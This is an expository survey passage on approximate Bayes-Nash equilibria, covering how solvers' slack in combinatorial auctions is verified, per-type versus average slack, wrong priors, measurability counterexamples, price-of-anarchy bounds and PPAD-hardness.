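For most auctions of several objects, nobody knows a formula for the equilibrium. Researchers compute strategies numerically and report ε as a measure of how far the result falls short of an exact equilibrium. Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, separate the search for good strategies from the measurement of ε, because a solver that does both at once can understate ε. They call this the *false precision problem*. In their example, a solver that allows only bids of zero immediately finds an "equilibrium" with ε = 0, because it has ruled out every deviation that would help.

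A careful measurement of the per-type slack goes as follows.

1. Fix every bidder's strategy. Bosshard and colleagues turn each strategy into a step function, in which all values between two neighbouring grid points lead to the same bid.
2. At each grid point, draw many combinations of the rivals' values, work out their bids and average the bidder's payoff from the prescribed bid.
3. Using the same kind of average, look for the best bid the bidder could make, including bids that the solver ignored during its search. The difference is the regret at that grid point.
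4. Find a limit on the regret of all the values between the grid points.
5. Add an allowance for the errors in steps 2 and 3, since the averages come from a finite sample and the search may have stopped short of the best bid.

The fourth step has to bound the regret at the infinitely many values between grid points, which Bosshard and colleagues do with a geometric argument. If values are independent, a fixed bid wins with the same probability whatever the bidder's own value is, so its expected payoff is a straight line in that value. The payoff from the best bid is the maximum of many such lines, so it is convex and lies on or below the chord between any two of its points. The regret inside an interval is therefore at most the gap between the chord and the line for the prescribed bid. Because both are straight, that gap is largest at one end of the interval, so checking the ends is enough.

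For example, let two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the rival bid half their value. A bid of b wins with probability 2b, so the best bid for a value v is v/2, with an expected payoff of v²/2. Suppose the bidder instead uses a step function with steps of width h, so that everyone with a value between w and w + h bids w/2. Their expected payoff is vw − w²/2, which falls short of the best payoff by (v − w)²/2, or at most h²/2. With 100 steps, no value has a regret above 0.00005.

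Bosshard and colleagues tested the method on an auction with two goods, where two "local" bidders each want one good and a "global" bidder wants both. Local bidders had values of up to 1 and the global bidder up to 2, and the algorithm reached an ε below 0.00001 in all 800 runs, with a median time of 107 seconds. They then tried six bidders and eight goods, with each bidder interested in two bundles, and obtained a bound of 0.0019. This took about 198 processor-hours when winners paid their bids and about 3,921 under a more complicated payment rule.

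### Neural solvers and the types they neglect

Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*, represent each bidder's strategy by a small neural network and let the networks bid against each other. The usual training method, which follows the slope of the payoff, would drive all bids to zero because a bidder's payoff jumps when a bid overtakes a rival's. The researchers instead try many small random changes to the network's parameters and move the parameters towards the changes that raised the average payoff.

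Their method took 81 minutes on one graphics card to solve a six-bidder auction in which winners pay their bids. The estimated average slack was 0.0015, and the estimated per-type slack was 0.0109. The average is not directly comparable to the 0.0019 of Bosshard and colleagues, which is a bound for every type.

The two kinds of slack come apart much further in some of their single-object auctions:

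| Bidders and values | Estimated average slack | Estimated per-type slack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, values spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 0.0011 | 0.0059 |
| 10 bidders, values spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0047 |
| 2 bidders, bell-shaped values around 15 | 0.0443 | 0.4394 |
| 10 bidders, bell-shaped values around 15 | 0.0118 | 2.1660 |

In the last row the per-type slack is over 180 times the average slack. The solver adjusts bids to raise the average payoff, and errors in the bids of rare types barely change that average. The large regrets probably belong to bidders with exceptionally high values, who are rare under the bell curve. Heidekrüger and colleagues give bidders with low values among many rivals as an example of a neglected region, but such bidders almost never win, whatever they bid, so they can't account for a regret above 2.

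Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues, from the same research group, later distinguished the two measures in *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*, writing κ for average slack and ε for per-type slack.

### Proved bounds and estimates from search

The figures in the table are estimates. Heidekrüger and colleagues tried 1,024 evenly spaced bids for each sampled value and averaged each bid's payoff over 4,096 draws of the rivals' values. This search can report too little regret, because it misses profitable deviations that lie between the bids it tries and types that the sample doesn't contain. It can also report too much, because it picks the bid with the highest *measured* payoff, which the sample often overstates. *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* (2023) uses a similar grid and treats the worst regret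 it finds as an upper bound on the average slack, which is safe only if the search errors are small.

The theorem of Bosshard and colleagues covers the values between grid points but takes the payoffs at the grid points as given. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, object that it ignores the errors from sampling and from an imperfect search for the best bid. Bosshard and colleagues acknowledge that their ε depends on the sampling and search settings. They doubled the number of samples for verification and found that repeating the measurement with different random numbers changed ε by less than a millionth.

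Pieroth and Sandholm include every source of error, which makes the guarantee much weaker. Their allowance for sampling error depends on the number of samples, N, and on a measure of the payoffs' complexity. For two bidders with payoffs between −1 and 1, a million samples and 95% confidence, their formula gives an allowance of about 0.028 even if the complexity measure is only 1. This is almost 3,000 times the 0.00001 that Bosshard and colleagues report. The allowance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many samples. The formula covers the worst case, and the true error is probably far smaller, though one can't prove that from the samples.

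They also need bids to rise with a bidder's value neither too quickly nor too slowly. If many types of a rival bid the same amount, a bidder can beat all of them by bidding slightly more, and a grid of bids may miss the resulting jump in the chance of winning. Reserve prices and budget limits cause this bunching.

### Solvers and correlated values

Correlation undermines the geometric argument because a fixed bid's chance of winning now varies with the bidder's value, so its payoff is not a straight line. Suppose a bidder has a value between 0.503 and 0.504 only when the rival's value is near zero, and the strategy is to bid about 0.25 at those values. The bidder could win with a bid close to zero and save almost 0.25. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 has no points in this range, so checking only the grid points misses this gain.

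Bosshard and colleagues recognise this possibility. In half of their 16 versions of the small auction, the two local bidders have the same value with probability one half and independent values otherwise. For these versions they report only the largest regret on a grid of 1,000 values, which they describe as a lower bound on ε. They argue that it is a good estimate because the grid estimate and the proved bound are almost equal in the eight versions with independent values. This is some reassurance about smooth cases, but beliefs can't change suddenly when values are independent.

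Heidekrüger and colleagues tested their solver on the same small auction with correlated values, under three payment rules. They did not report an estimate of the slack, because estimating it requires drawing the rivals' values from a separate posterior for each type. Instead, they tested the learned strategies against the known exact equilibrium and found a loss of at most 0.0003. This check can't be used in auctions whose equilibrium is unknown, where a solver would be most useful.

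Other solvers deal with correlation more directly. *A heuristic for estimating Nash equilibria in first-price auctions with correlated values* (2021) has bidders learn from each other's past bids, because the established methods rely on independence. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) replaces the continuous values and bids with finite lists and allows any prior. In this finite game, a player's average payoff is linear in their own strategy, so a linear programme can find the best reply exactly. The average slack is the best reply's payoff minus the current strategy's payoff. This calculation misses deviations to bids between the listed ones, so the result needs a separate bound on the error from using lists. Pieroth and Sandholm note that the bound Bichler and co-authors published in 2023 covers only single-object auctions and requires complete knowledge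 of the prior.

Pieroth and Sandholm's method works from samples even when values are correlated. With continuous values, no two samples contain the same type, so they sort types into bins and treat all types in a bin as having the same posterior. The error depends on how much the posteriors within a bin differ. Narrower bins reduce this error but leave fewer samples in each. With two bidders, the lowest complexity and a million samples divided equally among 100 bins, the formula's allowance for sampling error in each bin is about 0.13. The guarantee covers only the average slack, because a bin with widely differing posteriors has little effect on the average if bidders rarely fall into it. For independent values, they can bound the per-type slack.

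*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) extends the convexity argument to auctions held one after another. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) makes large auctions manageable by replacing the many bidders with an idealised crowd. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) reduce regret at every decision point, given the player's beliefs there. This approach is closer to the per-type definition than to the average one. They prove that the method converges in two-player zero-sum games and rely on experiments for other two-player games.

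*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) shows that a neural network can sometimes be verified exactly. The network decides who wins an object, and the property to verify is that a winner who raises their bid never loses as a result. Each unit computes a linear expression and replaces negative results with zero, so a mixed-integer programme (an optimisation method that can handle either-or choices) can represent the whole network and find the largest violation over all possible bids. Correlation does not prevent this check because the property depends only on the rule for choosing a winner, whereas the regret of a bidding strategy also depends on bidders' beliefs.

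### An allowance for a wrong prior

The players may also have computed an exact equilibrium, s, from a wrong prior. To find out how much a type could really save by deviating, we need to measure the error in its posterior. Let d be the *total variation distance* between the type's mistaken posterior and the correct one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Let L be the cost range.

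With the other players' strategies fixed, an action's expected cost is an average over their types. Correcting the posterior shifts a total probability of d from some combinations of types to others, and each shift changes the cost by at most L. The expected cost of any action therefore changes by at most dL. (Pieroth and Sandholm prove the inequality for continuous types and use it to compare the posteriors in a bin.) Write C̃ for a type's expected cost under the mistaken posterior and C for its true expected cost. Then for every action a,

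C(s) ≤ C̃(s) + dL ≤ C̃(a) + dL ≤ C(a) + 2dL.

The middle step holds because s is an exact equilibrium under the mistaken posterior. The per-type slack is therefore at most 2dL, where d is the largest distance between any type's mistaken posterior and its true one.

In the two drivers' game, the natural rule is an exact equilibrium for drivers who ignore the correlation and put the probability that the other is hurried at 0.5 instead of 0.8 or 0.2. The distance between the assumed and true probabilities is 0.3 and the cost range is 4, so the bound on the slack is 2 × 0.3 × 4 = 2.4, though the actual slack is only 0.2.

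Two features of the game explain the difference. First, the bound allows for the costs of both roads to change by 1.2 in opposite directions, but only the main road's cost changes, because the side road costs the same whatever the other driver does. This halves the bound to 1.2. Second, each type preferred its own road by 1 under the mistaken belief, so only the part of the error above 1 can cause regret, which leaves 0.2.

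The bound can be exact in another game. Suppose both roads are narrow, and a driver loses 5 when the other driver takes the same road and 1 otherwise. Drivers who ignore the correlation are indifferent between the roads, so the natural rule is again an exact equilibrium for them. With the correlation, a hurried driver meets the other on the main road with probability 0.8. Her expected loss is 4.2 there and would be 1.8 on the side road, so her regret is 2.4.

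The bound also applies to a strategy that was only approximately optimal under the mistaken prior, once its original slack is added to 2dL. If payoffs have a range of 1 and the posterior is off by one percentage point, the allowance for the prior is 0.02, which is 2,000 times a solver's computing error of 0.00001.

Unlike an indifferent player, one with a mistaken prior doesn't know that they could do better. Their strategy looks exactly optimal to them, and they will follow it until experience corrects the prior. *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition* (Hossain, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies traders who buy shares without knowing the distribution of one another's types or of market conditions, which may be correlated. The traders observe how prices moved, estimate what other purchases would have cost and adjust. Under certain conditions on how they learn, their strategies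 converge to the game's only equilibrium. In such a setting, ε measures how much the players still have to learn. If instead the players know the true prior and only the researcher is mistaken, a small ε means that they would lose little by following the researcher's strategy, but it doesn't give a reason to expect that they will.

### Why rare types need the most data

The same argument, applied to average costs instead of each type's costs, gives a similar bound on the average slack, where d is the distance between the two *priors*. A small error in the prior therefore guarantees a small average slack, but it guarantees little about the slack of a rare type, whose posterior can still be badly wrong.

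Suppose the drivers estimate their posteriors from a record of past days. A driver of a given type can use only the days on which they were of that type. From n such days, the estimated probability that the other driver is hurried is off by at most 1/(2√n) on average. With a cost range of 4, the bound 2dL becomes 4/√n, so 400 days of the right type are enough to bring it down to 0.2. The number of days on record that this takes depends on how common the type is:

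| Probability of the driver's type | Days needed if types are correlated | Days needed if types are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hurried) | 800 | 400 |
| 0.01 (bicycle on the roof) | 40,000 | 400 |
| 0.0001 (injured passenger) | 4,000,000 | 400 |

Four million days are about 11,000 years. If the drivers know that types are independent, they can learn about the other driver from every day on record, whatever their own type was that day, so the same 400 days are equally useful for every type. *Learning Utilities and Equilibria in Non-Truthful Auctions* (2020) notes the same difficulty for auctions. When values are correlated, a straightforward method of learning bidders' payoffs needs samples in proportion to the number of types.

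The data needed also grows with the number of types the other player has. If the other driver had 101 types instead of two, the same argument would imply 100 times as many days. Pieroth and Sandholm's bins reduce the data needed by assuming that similar types have similar posteriors and pooling their data. The estimate for a rare type then comes mostly from its more common neighbours, so it is wrong when the rare type's situation differs from theirs, as a day with an injured passenger differs from an ordinary relaxed day.

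## Does small slack mean play is close to an exact equilibrium?

Suppose a player chooses between an action that costs 1 and an action that costs 1 + ε, and the other players can't affect either cost. In the only equilibrium, the player always takes the cheaper action. Always taking the dearer one has a slack of just ε, but it is as far from the equilibrium as a strategy can be. (The distance between two profiles is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any action of any type, so it runs from 0 to 1.)

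This player's strategy is far from the equilibrium, but their cost is only ε higher. In other games, the costs are also far from their equilibrium values. Suppose two neighbours each choose between a quiet generator, which costs nothing, and a loud one, which costs its owner ε and the other neighbour 1. In the only equilibrium, both choose the quiet one and have zero cost. If both choose the loud one, each has a cost of 1 + ε but could save only ε by switching, because the rest comes from the other's generator. The slack is again ε, but the total cost is 2 + 2ε instead of zero. Players can also do better than they would in an exact equilibrium. Radner's firms earn 3 per period with a slack of 0.02, but would earn only 1 in an exact equilibrium.

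The two drivers' natural rule is much closer to an equilibrium, even though its slack of 0.2 is 5% of the cost range. In the nearest exact equilibrium, hurried drivers take the main road with probability 11/12 and relaxed drivers with probability 1/12, so the distance is 1/12. The average total cost is 6.2 instead of 6.

The games differ in how fast regret grows as play moves away from equilibrium. The main road's expected cost is 1 + 4q, where q is the probability of meeting the other driver there. Drivers who often take the wrong road therefore have little regret only if q is close to the value at which the two roads have equal expected costs. In the first game, regret is ε times the probability of choosing the higher-cost action, so it stays small however far play is from equilibrium.

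Even if play is close to *some* exact equilibrium, the total cost may also be hard to infer, because a game's equilibria can have very different totals. When one driver always takes the main road and the other never does, the total is 4, not 6. A planner who knew both types could reduce it to 3.8.

### How small the slack has to be

Play that is close to an exact equilibrium does have small slack. Suppose that in a two-player game with cost range L, every type starts from an exact equilibrium and moves at most η of its probability to other actions. A type's own move raises its cost by at most ηL. The other player's moves change the cost of the type's mixed action and the cost of its best alternative by at most ηL each. The type's regret is therefore at most 3ηL. This bound holds however the types are correlated, because each type's posterior weights on the other player's types add up to 1.

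A weaker guarantee does hold for any one finite game. For every distance δ > 0, there is some ε > 0 such that every profile with a slack of at most ε lies within δ of an exact equilibrium. Suppose this were false for some δ. Then there would be profiles with slack shrinking to zero that all stayed more than δ from every exact equilibrium. The set of all profiles is closed and bounded, so some of them would converge to a limit. Regret varies continuously with the profile, so the limit would have no regret and would be an exact equilibrium. But the profiles come arbitrarily close to their limit, which is a contradiction. Costs are also continuous, so they approach the costs of exact equilibria as the slack shrinks to zero. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) describes how the same kind of limit turns the existence of approximate equilibria into a proof of Nash's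 theorem.

The argument doesn't tell us how small ε has to be. The threshold is the smallest slack among all profiles at least δ away from every equilibrium, so calculating it directly requires knowing where the equilibria are. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, use this point to reconcile two older claims. Herbert Scarf warned that the step from "almost fixed" to "near a fixed point" is nonconstructive, whereas Robert Anderson proved theorems under which "almost" implies "near". The claims are compatible because Anderson considered one function at a time, while Scarf was considering methods that must work for every function. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, adds that if a method can only evaluate a function at points of its choice, no finite number of evaluations guarantees finding a point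 near a fixed point.

In the opening game, play with a slack of 10⁻⁵⁰ can be far from an exact equilibrium only because one of the costs has fifty decimal places. For ordinary two-player games, we can choose a safe ε based on the size of the numbers in the game. Etessami and Yannakakis show that some ε with only polynomially many digits in the size of the game and of δ guarantees that play is within δ of an exact equilibrium. This is because each player's expected costs are linear in the other's probabilities, so the equilibria solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. The same holds for two-player Bayesian games, because their agents' game splits into pairwise games, which keeps the expected costs linear.

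With three or more players, expected costs involve products of probabilities, and a game can use these products to create extremely small numbers. Suppose two players each take some action with probability 1/2. They both take it with probability 1/4. Suitable costs can force a new player to act with exactly this probability:

- A checker bets on whichever is more likely, the first two players both acting or the new player acting.
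- The new player wants to act only if the checker bets on the first two.

If the new player acted too rarely, the checker would bet on the first two, and the new player would want to act all the time. If the new player acted too often, the checker would bet on the new player, who would then want to stop. So the probabilities must be equal.

Two such new players can serve as the starting pair for another round, and each round squares the probability. After ten rounds, the probability is 1/2¹⁰²⁴, whose first non-zero digit is in the 309th decimal place. A last player then chooses between an action with an expected cost of 1 and an action with an expected cost of 1 plus this probability. All the costs listed in the full game are small whole numbers, but it contains the opening game with a tiny ε.

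Etessami and Yannakakis prove that three players are enough for this effect. In the games they describe, some profiles have slack so small that writing it down takes exponentially more digits than describing the game, yet these profiles lie at distance 1 from every exact equilibrium. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) finds a similar effect in potential games, where a single function gives what every player gains or loses by switching. For every n, it constructs a game with two actions per player and a number of players proportional to n. Perturbing this game by any amount between (1/2)^(2ⁿ) and 1/2 produces a game with an exact equilibrium at distance 1/2 from every equilibrium of the original.

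These are worst cases, and play can be close to an equilibrium at a much larger slack, as in the drivers' game. But we can't conclude from a small ε alone that a computed profile is near an equilibrium. We also need information about the particular game, such as how steeply regret rises around the profile.

### Why the limit argument fails with infinitely many types

Suppose two people each choose between two meeting places, A and B. If both go to A, each has a cost of 0. If both go to B, each has a cost of 1, and if they go to different places, each has a cost of 3. Before choosing, both see the same random number between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect the costs.

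In the k-th profile of a sequence, both people go to A if the k-th binary digit of the number is 0 and to B if it is 1. They always meet, and neither can gain by going elsewhere, so every profile is an exact equilibrium. As k grows, the strategies switch between A and B over shorter and shorter intervals of numbers. The only natural limit is for each person to go to A with probability 1/2, whatever the number. In that limit they choose independently, so they miss each other half the time. Going to A costs 1.5 on average and going to B costs 2, so each has a regret of 0.25 and the limit is not an exact equilibrium.

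This could not happen if each person saw a separate, independent number. Neither could learn anything about the other's digits from their own, so each person's rapidly switching strategy would already look like independent coin tosses to the other.

Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber proved in 1985 that an equilibrium exists if the prior is not too different from the independent prior that keeps each player's own distribution of types. Their condition, *absolute continuity*, requires that any event with probability zero under the independent prior also have probability zero under the true one. This is the support condition for moving correlation into the costs, applied to that independent prior.

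The condition allows strong correlation. Two numbers that always lie within 0.01 of each other can satisfy it, as can any types with a joint probability density. Every finite game satisfies it too. It rules out the meeting game, where both people see the same number, and the small auction in which two bidders have the same value half the time. That auction has a known equilibrium, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

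### Games with no equilibrium to be close to

In 2003, Robert Simon presented a three-player game that violates the condition and has many equilibria, but none in *measurable* strategies. A strategy is measurable if the set of types that play in a given way has a well-defined probability. Without measurability, a player's average payoff may be undefined. Hellman and Levy point out that one can turn any such game into one with no equilibrium at all by adding a player whose payoff depends on an average of the others' actions.

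The difficulty comes from chains of beliefs. A type may consider only a few types of the other players possible, but those types consider further types possible, and so on. In Simon's game, each chain reaches only countably many states, so it has probability zero. Every chain has an equilibrium on its own, but the players need a measurable rule that selects an equilibrium for each of the uncountably many chains, and no such rule exists.

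In a simplified picture, each point on a circle of length 1 is linked to the points a fixed irrational distance away on either side, and an equilibrium requires linked points to take opposite actions, A and B. On one chain of linked points, we can pick any point and alternate from there, but no measurable rule can do this for the whole circle. Under such a rule, moving one step along the chain would swap A and B, so the set of A points would have probability 1/2. Moving two steps would swap them back, so rotating the circle by two steps would leave the set of A points unchanged. But an irrational rotation leaves a measurable set unchanged only if the set has probability 0 or 1.

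If linked points need to take opposite actions only most of the time, a measurable rule exists. Mark an arc of length 0.001 on the circle. Each point counts the steps back to the last time its chain was in the arc, and takes A if the count is even and B if it is odd. Linked points can now take the same action only where a chain enters the arc, which affects at most 0.2% of the circle. Average slack permits this because the types with large regrets are rare, whereas per-type slack does not. Simon and Tomkowicz (2017), in *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria*, describe such sets as a kind of firewall, in which a player acts foolishly and so absorbs the problem for everybody else. (Mixing A and B equally at every point would also avoid the problem, so a real counterexample needs costs that discourage mixing.)

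Some games have approximate equilibria under one definition but not another. In 2014, Ziv Hellman published a two-player game that has no measurable approximate equilibrium with small *per-type* slack. Simon and Tomkowicz note that the same game has one with *average* slack ε for every positive ε.

Simon and Tomkowicz then constructed a three-player game that rules out small average slack as well. Each state has its own random bit and leads to two other states. One player wants to follow a parity rule, choosing 0 if the sum of the state's bit and the choices at the next two states is even, and 1 if it is odd. The other two players relay these choices. The payoffs discourage mixing, so in any measurable profile with an average slack of at most 1/1000, the first player mixes in less than 0.16% of states and the parity rule holds in all but 0.4%.

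These properties are incompatible with measurability. A measurable strategy must be almost predictable from finitely many bits, but the parity rule makes each choice depend on more and more of them. However many bits we know, the two choices remain about equally likely in most states. Firewalls no longer help because the chains branch. One break isolates a long stretch of a single chain, but isolating part of a branching structure takes a number of breaks proportional to its size.

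Some payoffs in this game are as high as 2,000, so a slack of 1/1000 is at most half a millionth of the payoff range. The theorem does not rule out approximate equilibria with a larger slack that would still be tiny in most applications. *A Measure Theoretic Paradox from a continuous colouring rule* (2022) gives a two-player game that also has no approximate equilibrium with small average slack. The result holds even if one assigns probabilities to more sets than the usual measurable ones, as long as these probabilities respect the structure of the players' information.

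### Information structures that guarantee an equilibrium

Hellman and Levy identify which chains of beliefs can prevent a measurable equilibrium when each type considers only finitely or countably many states possible. If the answers to a countable list of measurable yes-or-no questions determine which chain contains the true state, a measurable equilibrium always exists, because one can select an equilibrium for each chain measurably. If no such list exists, some choice of payoffs produces a game with no measurable equilibrium. On the circle, no such list exists because each chain passes arbitrarily close to every point.

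Another guarantee applies when the players' information is *nested*, meaning that they can be ranked so that each knows the types of everyone below. For example, a company's managers may know everything its large investors know, and the large investors everything its small investors know. Nested information can violate Milgrom and Weber's condition, as it does when two people see the same number. Jacobovic and Solan proved in 2024 that games with nested information have approximate equilibria for every positive ε. The slack is per-type if there are finitely many possible actions and payoffs, and average more generally. In 2026, they and Yehuda John Levy proved that such games have an exact equilibrium if the players have finitely many actions and the payoffs are bounded.

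The proof uses the fact that, when information is nested among n players, the first n levels of the belief hierarchy determine the rest. With two players, for example, if player 1 knows everything player 2 knows, player 1 has no uncertainty about player 2's beliefs, so the higher levels add nothing new. The three researchers approximate these first n levels by a finite game, whose exact equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the original, and then let the slack shrink to zero. They construct the exact equilibrium one player at a time, starting with the least informed. This prevents the limit from introducing the kind of correlation that arises in the meeting game, which the players' types cannot explain.

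### When the prior changes slightly

Suppose s is an exact equilibrium under one prior and the true prior is slightly different. The bound for a wrong prior ensures that the average slack of s remains small. This is the basic reason for the continuity that *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* attributes to a 1995 result by Engl. The slack of a rare type can still be large, because a tiny change in the prior can reverse what that type believes about the other players.

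In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet used their idea of common p-belief to show how to keep most of the equilibrium despite this. Here is a version of their argument for finite games.

1. Find a group of types, G, with two properties. Every type in G has a new posterior within δ of its old one, and it believes with probability at least 1 − δ that the other players' types are also in G.
2. Let every type in G play as in s. The types outside G then face a smaller game among themselves. Let them play an exact equilibrium of it, so that they have no regret.
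3. For a type in G, the change in its posterior moves the expected cost of each action by at most δL. The new behaviour of types outside G moves it by at most another δL.
4. Regret is a difference between two expected costs, so it is at most 4δL for every type in G.

If all the players' types are in G with prior probability at least 1 − δ, then everyone's actions also match the original strategies with at least that probability. Whenever all the types are in G, the second property in step 1 makes this fact common (1 − δ)-belief.

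In the electronic mail game, this method fails for the types who know that the state is 2. The risk of losing messages changes the first sender's posterior too much for that type to be in G, and excluding it also excludes every later type in the chain.

The two conditions that Kajii and Morris place on nearby priors correspond to the two requirements on G. If two priors fail these conditions, there is a coordination game that distinguishes the priors. In that game, some types have an action that is best whatever the others do, types that expect to meet them choose it too, and the action spreads as in the electronic mail game.

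These results assume that every combination of types is a separate state of the world, which makes it difficult to compare situations with different sets of types. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* removes this restriction by identifying each type with its hierarchy of beliefs about a fixed, finite set of states that affect payoffs. It finds that two information structures have similar equilibrium outcomes in every game exactly when there is a high probability of approximate common knowledge that the players' beliefs are similar under both. (It uses a broader idea of equilibrium, which lets players coordinate on signals that don't change their beliefs.)

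The necessity proof needs a new construction because the payoffs can no longer directly determine a best action for particular types. The players first report their beliefs about one another's beliefs and are rewarded for accuracy. They then play a coordination game in which the best action depends on the report.

In many applied models, the extra condition reduces to ordinary closeness of probabilities. This happens if types are independent, if they are perfectly correlated, or if all the information structures being compared share a fixed, finite set of types. The condition matters only if the number of types is unbounded and the correlation is imperfect, as in the electronic mail game. The same work shows that every information structure can be approximated by ones with finitely many types per player, in which no two types of a player have the same belief about the state.

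### How slack affects the total cost

A bound on the total cost can hold even if a profile is far from every exact equilibrium. The *price of anarchy* compares the expected total cost in the worst equilibrium with the lowest expected total cost that a planner who knew everyone's type could achieve. Many bounds on the price of anarchy come from a property called *smoothness* and extend easily to approximate equilibria.

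For example, suppose each of n drivers chooses one road, and the cost of a road to each of its users is the number of drivers on it. A driver's type is the list of roads that they can use. Write C(a) for the total cost of an action profile a. Let a* be the planner's choice for one combination of types and a any choice for another. The game is smooth with constants λ and μ if, for all such profiles,

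Σ cᵢ(a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(a*) + μ · C(a), summed over all drivers i.

The left side adds up each driver's cost of taking the planner's road while the others stick to a. If a road has y drivers under a* and x under a, each of the y drivers would have a cost of at most x + 1 there, so the road contributes at most y(x + 1). For whole numbers, this is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². Since a road with x drivers has a total cost of x², the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3.

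Now let s be a profile with average slack ε, and suppose that types are independent.

1. Each driver considers a deviation. They invent types for the other drivers by drawing them from the prior, work out the planner's choice for their own real type and these invented ones, and take their own road in it. By the definition of slack, following s costs each driver at most ε more on average than this deviation.
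2. Because types are independent, the real and the invented types of the others have the same distribution and are equally unrelated to the driver's own type. We can therefore swap them without changing the average cost of the deviation.
3. After the swap, every driver takes the planner's road for the real types, while the others follow s for a separate draw of types. Adding up over the drivers and applying smoothness gives C(s) ≤ λ · OPT + μ · C(s) + nε, where C(s) is the expected total cost and OPT is the planner's.

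Rearranging gives

C(s) ≤ (λ · OPT + nε) / (1 − μ).

Fujii proves the key inequality, including the swap, for exact equilibria and for payoffs instead of costs. Allowing slack only adds the term nε. In the road example, the bound becomes 2.5 · OPT + 1.5nε, so a slack of 0.1 per driver adds at most 0.15 per driver. Bounding the average slack is enough, because the argument doesn't treat any type separately.

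The added term, nε / (1 − μ), is small only if μ is well below 1. It is not small in the game between the neighbours with the generators, which is smooth only if μ is at least 1/(1 + ε). At that minimum, the term equals 2 + 2ε, which is the total cost when both neighbours choose the loud generator.

The second step fails when types are correlated. The other drivers' real types are then related to the driver's own type, but the invented types are not, so swapping them changes the average. If the driver instead draws the invented types from their posterior given the driver's own type, the swap works, but each driver then draws from a different distribution. The inequalities no longer refer to one common profile, so we can't add them up and apply smoothness.

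The total cost can then be far above the bound, even in an exact equilibrium. Suppose each driver can use two roads. One is private to that driver and the other is open to everybody, but the drivers can't tell which is which. A planner who sees all the lists can identify the shared road and send each driver to their private one, for a total cost of n. Now suppose every driver picks one of their two roads at random. Either road is the shared one with probability 1/2, and a driver on the shared road meets (n − 1)/2 others on average. Both roads therefore have an expected cost of 1 + (n − 1)/4, so nobody has any regret. The expected total is (n + 3)/4 times the planner's. With 37 drivers this ratio is 10, whereas with independent types it could be at most 2.5.

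A weaker bound survives if the correlation is moderate. Suppose no posterior makes any combination of the others' types more than B times as likely as the prior does. Each driver can draw the invented types from their posterior, and replacing that posterior with the prior after the swap then costs at most a factor of B. The result is

C(s) ≤ (Bλ · OPT + nε) / (1 − Bμ),

provided that Bμ is below 1. For the road game, B must therefore be less than 3. At B = 1.6, the value in the two drivers' original game, the bound rises from 2.5 to about 5.7 times the planner's cost, and the added term from 1.5nε to about 2.1nε.

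## Does allowing slack make an equilibrium easier to find?

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite Bayesian game has an equilibrium, but it gives no practical way to find one. If the players would ignore a saving of 1% of the cost range, a computer only has to find a profile in which no player can save more than that by deviating. With correlated types, this is often not much quicker than finding an exact equilibrium.

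### What PPAD-completeness means

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem could also be used to quickly solve problems such as deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a graph so that connected vertices differ. Fast here means running in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Many NP-hard problems ask whether a solution exists. A mixed-strategy equilibrium always exists, so the difficulty of finding one needs a different measure.

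Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994 for search problems in which an argument like the following guarantees a solution. A building has 2ⁿ rooms, each with at most one door in and one door out, and a visitor starts in a room with a door out but no door in. The visitor can never return to an earlier room, because its only door in is already part of the route and the starting room has none. The route must therefore end in a room with a door in but no door out. The task is to find this room or any other room, apart from the start, with exactly one door. A short program lists the doors of any given room, but the route can pass through exponentially many rooms.

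A problem is in PPAD if one can translate it into this search, and PPAD-complete if one can also translate the search into it. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. This claim is about the worst case, so numerical solvers can still succeed on particular auctions.

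### From a network of players to two players with many types

By 2009, researchers had shown that finding an approximate equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game is PPAD-complete if the slack has to shrink as the game grows. In 2016, Aviad Rubinstein proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is also hard with constant slack in games with many players on a network. Each player has two actions and at most three neighbours, plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, and must use the same action in all of these games. Every edge of the network joins a player on the left side to a player on the right side.

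Rubinstein then derived a theorem about Bayesian games. For some constant ε, finding a profile with per-type slack ε is PPAD-complete, even with two players who each have a constant number of actions. The idea is easiest to see in a version where costs may depend on both players' types:

1. Player 1 takes over the left side of the network and player 2 the right side. Each vertex becomes a type of the player who controls its side.
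2. Nature picks an edge at random, with all edges equally likely. It tells player 1 the left end and player 2 the right end.
3. Each player chooses an action for their vertex, and the game on that edge determines their costs.

A type with d neighbours assigns probability 1/d to each of them and zero to the opponent's other types. Its expected cost is therefore the vertex's total cost in the network game divided by d, and its regret scales the same way. Since d is at most 3, a profile with per-type slack ε gives every player in the network game a regret of at most 3ε. A fast algorithm for the Bayesian game would therefore solve the network game too.

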